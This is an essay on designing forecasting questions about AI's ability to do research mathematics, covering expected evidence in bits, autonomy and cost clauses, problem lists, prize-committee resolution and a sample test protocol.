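Naming a threshold in advance helps only if people with short timelines and people with long timelines assign different probabilities to AI reaching it. Those two probabilities are enough to work out, before the result is known, how much evidence the question is likely to produce.

### How much evidence to expect

Suppose forecaster A gives an event probability p and forecaster B gives it q. A's lead in log score will be log₂(p/q) bits if the event happens and log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) bits if it doesn't. A believes the event will happen with probability p, so A expects to gain

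p·log₂(p/q) + (1 − p)·log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise. B can do the same calculation with the roles swapped and will also expect to gain, so both are willing to bet.

For Yudkowsky's 16% against Christiano's 8%, the sum is

0.16 × 1 + 0.84 × (−0.13) ≈ 0.05 bits.

For forecasts of 70% and 20%, it is

0.7 × 1.81 + 0.3 × (−1.42) ≈ 0.84 bits.

Yudkowsky could have expected as much evidence from one question of the second kind as from about 17 independent bets like the olympiad one.

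The olympiad bet looked like a weak test beforehand because both men expected the uninformative result, no gold medal. The informative result, a gold medal, happened anyway, and Yudkowsky gained 20 times what he had expected to, but nobody could have counted on that when choosing the question.

| Question | Forecasts | Expected by the higher forecaster | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
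| Olympiad gold, Yudkowsky and Christiano | 16% and 8% | 0.05 bits | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Olympiad gold, XPT experts and superforecasters | 8.6% and 2.3% | 0.08 bits | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| Millennium problem by 2030, LEAP superforecasters and experts | 20.5% and 20.4% | 0.00 bits | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Same question, upper and lower quartiles of LEAP's experts | 50% and 10% | 0.74 bits | 2.32 | 0.85 |
| A good question | 70% and 20% | 0.84 bits | 1.81 | 1.42 |

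As LEAP's Millennium question shows, anyone designing a test should collect numbers from particular people first, instead of assuming that two well-known groups disagree.

### How much help and money to allow

In 2025 a clause about public access or proof format could decide how a forecast resolved. For research mathematics, the clause about autonomy is likely to cause the most trouble. To explain this clause, the creator of Manifold's *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* said that a proof like that of the four-colour theorem, where a computer worked through a long list of cases, would not count, but a correct answer to a simple prompt would. A trader replied that these examples gave no way to judge a new kind of case.

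OpenAI is the only named author on the Navier–Stokes paper, but the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that the paper describes the work as a joint product of mathematicians and AI models. If a question requires the AI to have worked "independently", somebody has to decide whether it did.

Restricting what people may do is easier than estimating how much they contributed. If the organisers write the prompt, run the system themselves and send it nothing more, nobody has to work out which ideas came from people and which from the system. First Proof's second round worked this way, but most companies declined to take part, so the terms should also cover what happens if nobody will supply a system.

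When Epoch AI launched its open-problems collection, it listed several reasons why a solution might mean less than it seemed to. An obscure earlier result might already have contained most of the solution, a company might have run an ordinary search on a supercomputer for a month, or the checking program might have accepted an answer that missed the point. Other question writers could copy this list, because a rule for excluding certain solutions is much more convincing if it was written down before the result.

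Without a cost limit, a question partly measures how much a company is willing to spend. The Navier–Stokes proof took about 130 billion tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one) and millions of dollars, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). It would therefore have exceeded the $100,000 limit in Litt and Besiroglu's bet. The limit also has to cover failed attempts, because with a cap of $10,000 per attempt, a company could still spend $10 million on a thousand attempts.

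### One famous problem or a list

A question about one famous problem is easy to understand, but the answer depends heavily on luck and on whether a company decides to try the problem. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls somebody asking at dinner whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years away. Aaronson replied that nobody could be sure of such things anymore, and woke the next morning to Alpöge's announcement.

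Fixing the list of problems in advance reduces the effect of luck. OpenAI's September run was a small example. The company set its model on all six remaining Millennium problems, and it solved one. "We didn't expect it to solve any," OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told reporters, according to The Pioneer. Six problems are too few to give a reliable success rate.

ProofAtlas offers a downloadable list of 500 problems with fixed ranks. The question's terms would have to exclude special cases, which somebody has already solved for 243 of the problems. Only 148 have a dated note on their status, so a specialist would have to confirm that each problem was still open on the question's first day.

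The threshold should lie between the numbers the two sides expect. If one side expects AI to solve about 20 problems out of 100 and the other about 50, they will disagree about whether it solves at least 35 but mostly agree about whether it solves at least 5 or at least 90. Asking each forecaster for a probability distribution over the number solved is even better. Treating each problem as an independent test would repeat the mistake of multiplying the XPT's four AI results together.

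Organisers must also decide whether to publish the problems beforehand. If the list is public, anyone can check that the selection was fair, but a company can train its model for those problems. Unpublished lemmas like First Proof's prevent this, but they are probably easier than open problems. Organisers who keep a list secret can publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that lets others check later that the list hasn't changed.

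### Who decides, and when

Prize committees are independent and know the subject, but they work slowly and answer a different question from the one forecasters care about. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which its board approved in 2018, imposes more conditions than the two-year wait that Mayland allowed for. The institute doesn't accept submissions, and the solution must appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. After the wait, the institute decides whether the solution deserves detailed consideration. If so, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the field. The institute can then give the prize to one person, divide it among several, or award it to no one.

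The institute doesn't have to explain its decisions. It can include the author of earlier work in the award if the solution depends on that work, and it can withhold the prize if it can't settle who deserves the credit. Both rules could matter for Navier–Stokes, given the dispute with Buckmaster and the reliance on earlier work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI has also said it won't claim the money. A forecast that AI would "win a Millennium Prize" could therefore fail for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. One of the Manifold questions on these problems depends on an officially accepted submission to the institute, which can't exist.

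The Clay Mathematics Institute has commented on both AI results. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and called the prize process "deliberately unhurried". On 4 December, its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement of a formally verified Riemann proof a moment of enormous historic significance, and added that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. The institute acknowledges that it wrote its rules when formal checking was far less developed, but says their principles still hold and concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding. Lean can establish only correctness, so a proof of 17 million lines that nobody can follow could be correct and still go without a prize for decades.

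The December statement also makes LEAP's Millennium question hard to resolve. The question requires credible reports by the institute that somebody has found a solution. The institute has now publicly discussed Alpöge's announcement that a proof "had been found and formally verified", but without giving its own verdict. Two honest judges could disagree about whether that is enough. It would be better for a question about AI's ability to resolve based on the proof itself, and to ask about the prize separately.

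Formal checking can't settle every problem either. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of formal statements, gives a usable target for the Riemann hypothesis and accepts any of four versions of Navier–Stokes, but it marks its statement of the Hodge conjecture as incomplete. The Yang–Mills problem requires both constructing a quantum field theory that satisfies certain axioms and proving that it has a "mass gap", roughly that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. According to MathWorld, an online encyclopedia, specialists who assessed a Lean submission reported a construction satisfying the axioms, but the mass gap remains open. Forecasters who had bet on "progress on Yang–Mills" would already disagree about whether that construction counts.

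### What forecasters might still disagree about

Asking whether AI will resolve another famous conjecture would probably be a poor test now. Suppose people with short timelines gave a 95% chance that AI would resolve another of the 100 most-discussed problems in 2027, and people with long timelines gave 85%. The expected evidence from the outcome would be only 0.07 bits.

Existing questions on forecasting sites mostly concern the Millennium problems. On Metaculus, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) drew forecasts from 230 people, who put the chance at 38% in November 2025. A related question at the time had a median of December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis, 33 years too late. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* stood at 58% in January 2025 and has since closed to new forecasts. Traders on Manifold's *Will Artificial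 Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* gave 31% in July 2025. LEAP's forecasts date from September 2025.

These forecasts all predate the Navier–Stokes proof, so they don't show what anyone believes today. New forecasts on the same questions would not help much, because the remaining uncertainty is largely about whether the Clay Institute will accept the proofs and whether AI will get the credit.

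The things that mathematicians have suggested AI still can't do, such as building new theories, look more promising. In July 2026 Epoch AI wrote that even AI's most impressive results had applied known techniques, and that inventing a theory from scratch to solve a problem would be a significant step. Nobody can tell in advance which problems need a new theory, so specialists would have to read the solutions before a question about this could be settled. Some specialists already see completely new constructions in OpenAI's October proofs, and there is no agreed boundary between a construction and a theory. A workable definition might require that other mathematicians have used the AI's concepts in, say, 20 papers on different problems.

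A forecaster could also ask about explaining proofs, for example whether, by a given date, an AI will write an account of the Riemann proof that lets number theorists apply its method to another problem. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, Brune and van Erven (2026) use Terence Tao's phrase "proof abundance" for the new situation, in which insight, new concepts and maps of the subject are scarce. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) similarly want mathematicians to concentrate on understanding, judgement and communication. Aaronson expects some of the ideas in the October papers to have practical value once mathematicians understand them, but notes that people could leave that understanding to AI too.

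Another ability to consider is choosing what to work on. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) would rather ask what mathematicians want to happen to mathematics than what will happen to it, because the latter question makes them spectators. Taken literally, deciding what mathematicians want is not something AI can take over by becoming more capable, so there is nothing to forecast. The testable version is whether specialists prefer the problems an AI chooses to the ones their colleagues choose.

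None of these mathematicians gave probabilities, and they have a reason to hope that AI won't take over the remaining work. Litt also thought the models lacked important abilities, and he conceded his bet more than three years early. But people with long timelines expect AI to stay weak at open-ended work, and choosing problems and explaining proofs are the parts of mathematics most like that work. Disagreement about these tasks should therefore be more closely tied to disagreement about AGI.

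### An example

*By the end of 2027, will specialists prefer an AI's research to a professional mathematician's in at least 12 of 30 fields, when the AI chooses its own questions?*

1. The organisers recruit 30 mathematicians from different fields, each with a finished paper that is not yet public. They publish a digital fingerprint of the papers before the test.
2. They name one AI system in advance, released or not, and run it themselves. It receives the name of each field, access to the published literature and the same instructions every time. Nobody sends it anything further.
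3. In each field the AI must pose a question that is not already in print, answer it with a proof, and submit one paper. It may use at most $10,000 of computation per field, including failed attempts.
4. Three specialists per field read both papers in the same format, without knowing which is the AI's. Each picks the one that would do more for the field, and the majority decides. The AI loses the field if two of the three find a serious error in its paper or find that it repeats known work.
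5. The question resolves YES if the AI wins at least 12 fields and NO if it wins fewer. If the organisers don't complete all 30 comparisons by 31 December 2027, the question is void.

The threshold of 12 allows for chance. An AI whose papers specialists would prefer half the time in the long run has about a 90% chance of reaching it, and one whose papers they would prefer a quarter of the time has about a 5% chance. Specialists might still recognise an AI's prose, so each should also guess which paper is the AI's.

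For this question to provide an expected 0.84 bits of evidence, people with short timelines would need to give YES a probability of about 70% and people with long timelines about 20%. A YES would then favour the first group by 1.8 bits, and a NO would favour the second by 1.4. Anyone who expects AI to make human AI researchers unnecessary during 2027 should find 70% easy to accept. Someone who expects AGI around 2050 might say 20%, but might also say 60% because they consider mathematics a special case. The expected evidence would then be only 0.03 bits, and the question would not be worth the organisers' $300,000.

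Each forecaster should also state in advance what they would believe about AGI after a YES and after a NO. Someone who gives a YES a 20% chance and AGI by 2035 a 10% chance might raise the AGI forecast to 20% after a YES and lower it to 7.5% after a NO. These numbers are consistent with the original forecast because 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 7.5% = 10%. If a forecaster would stay at 10% either way, the question can test whether they understand AI mathematics, but the answer can't change their timeline.
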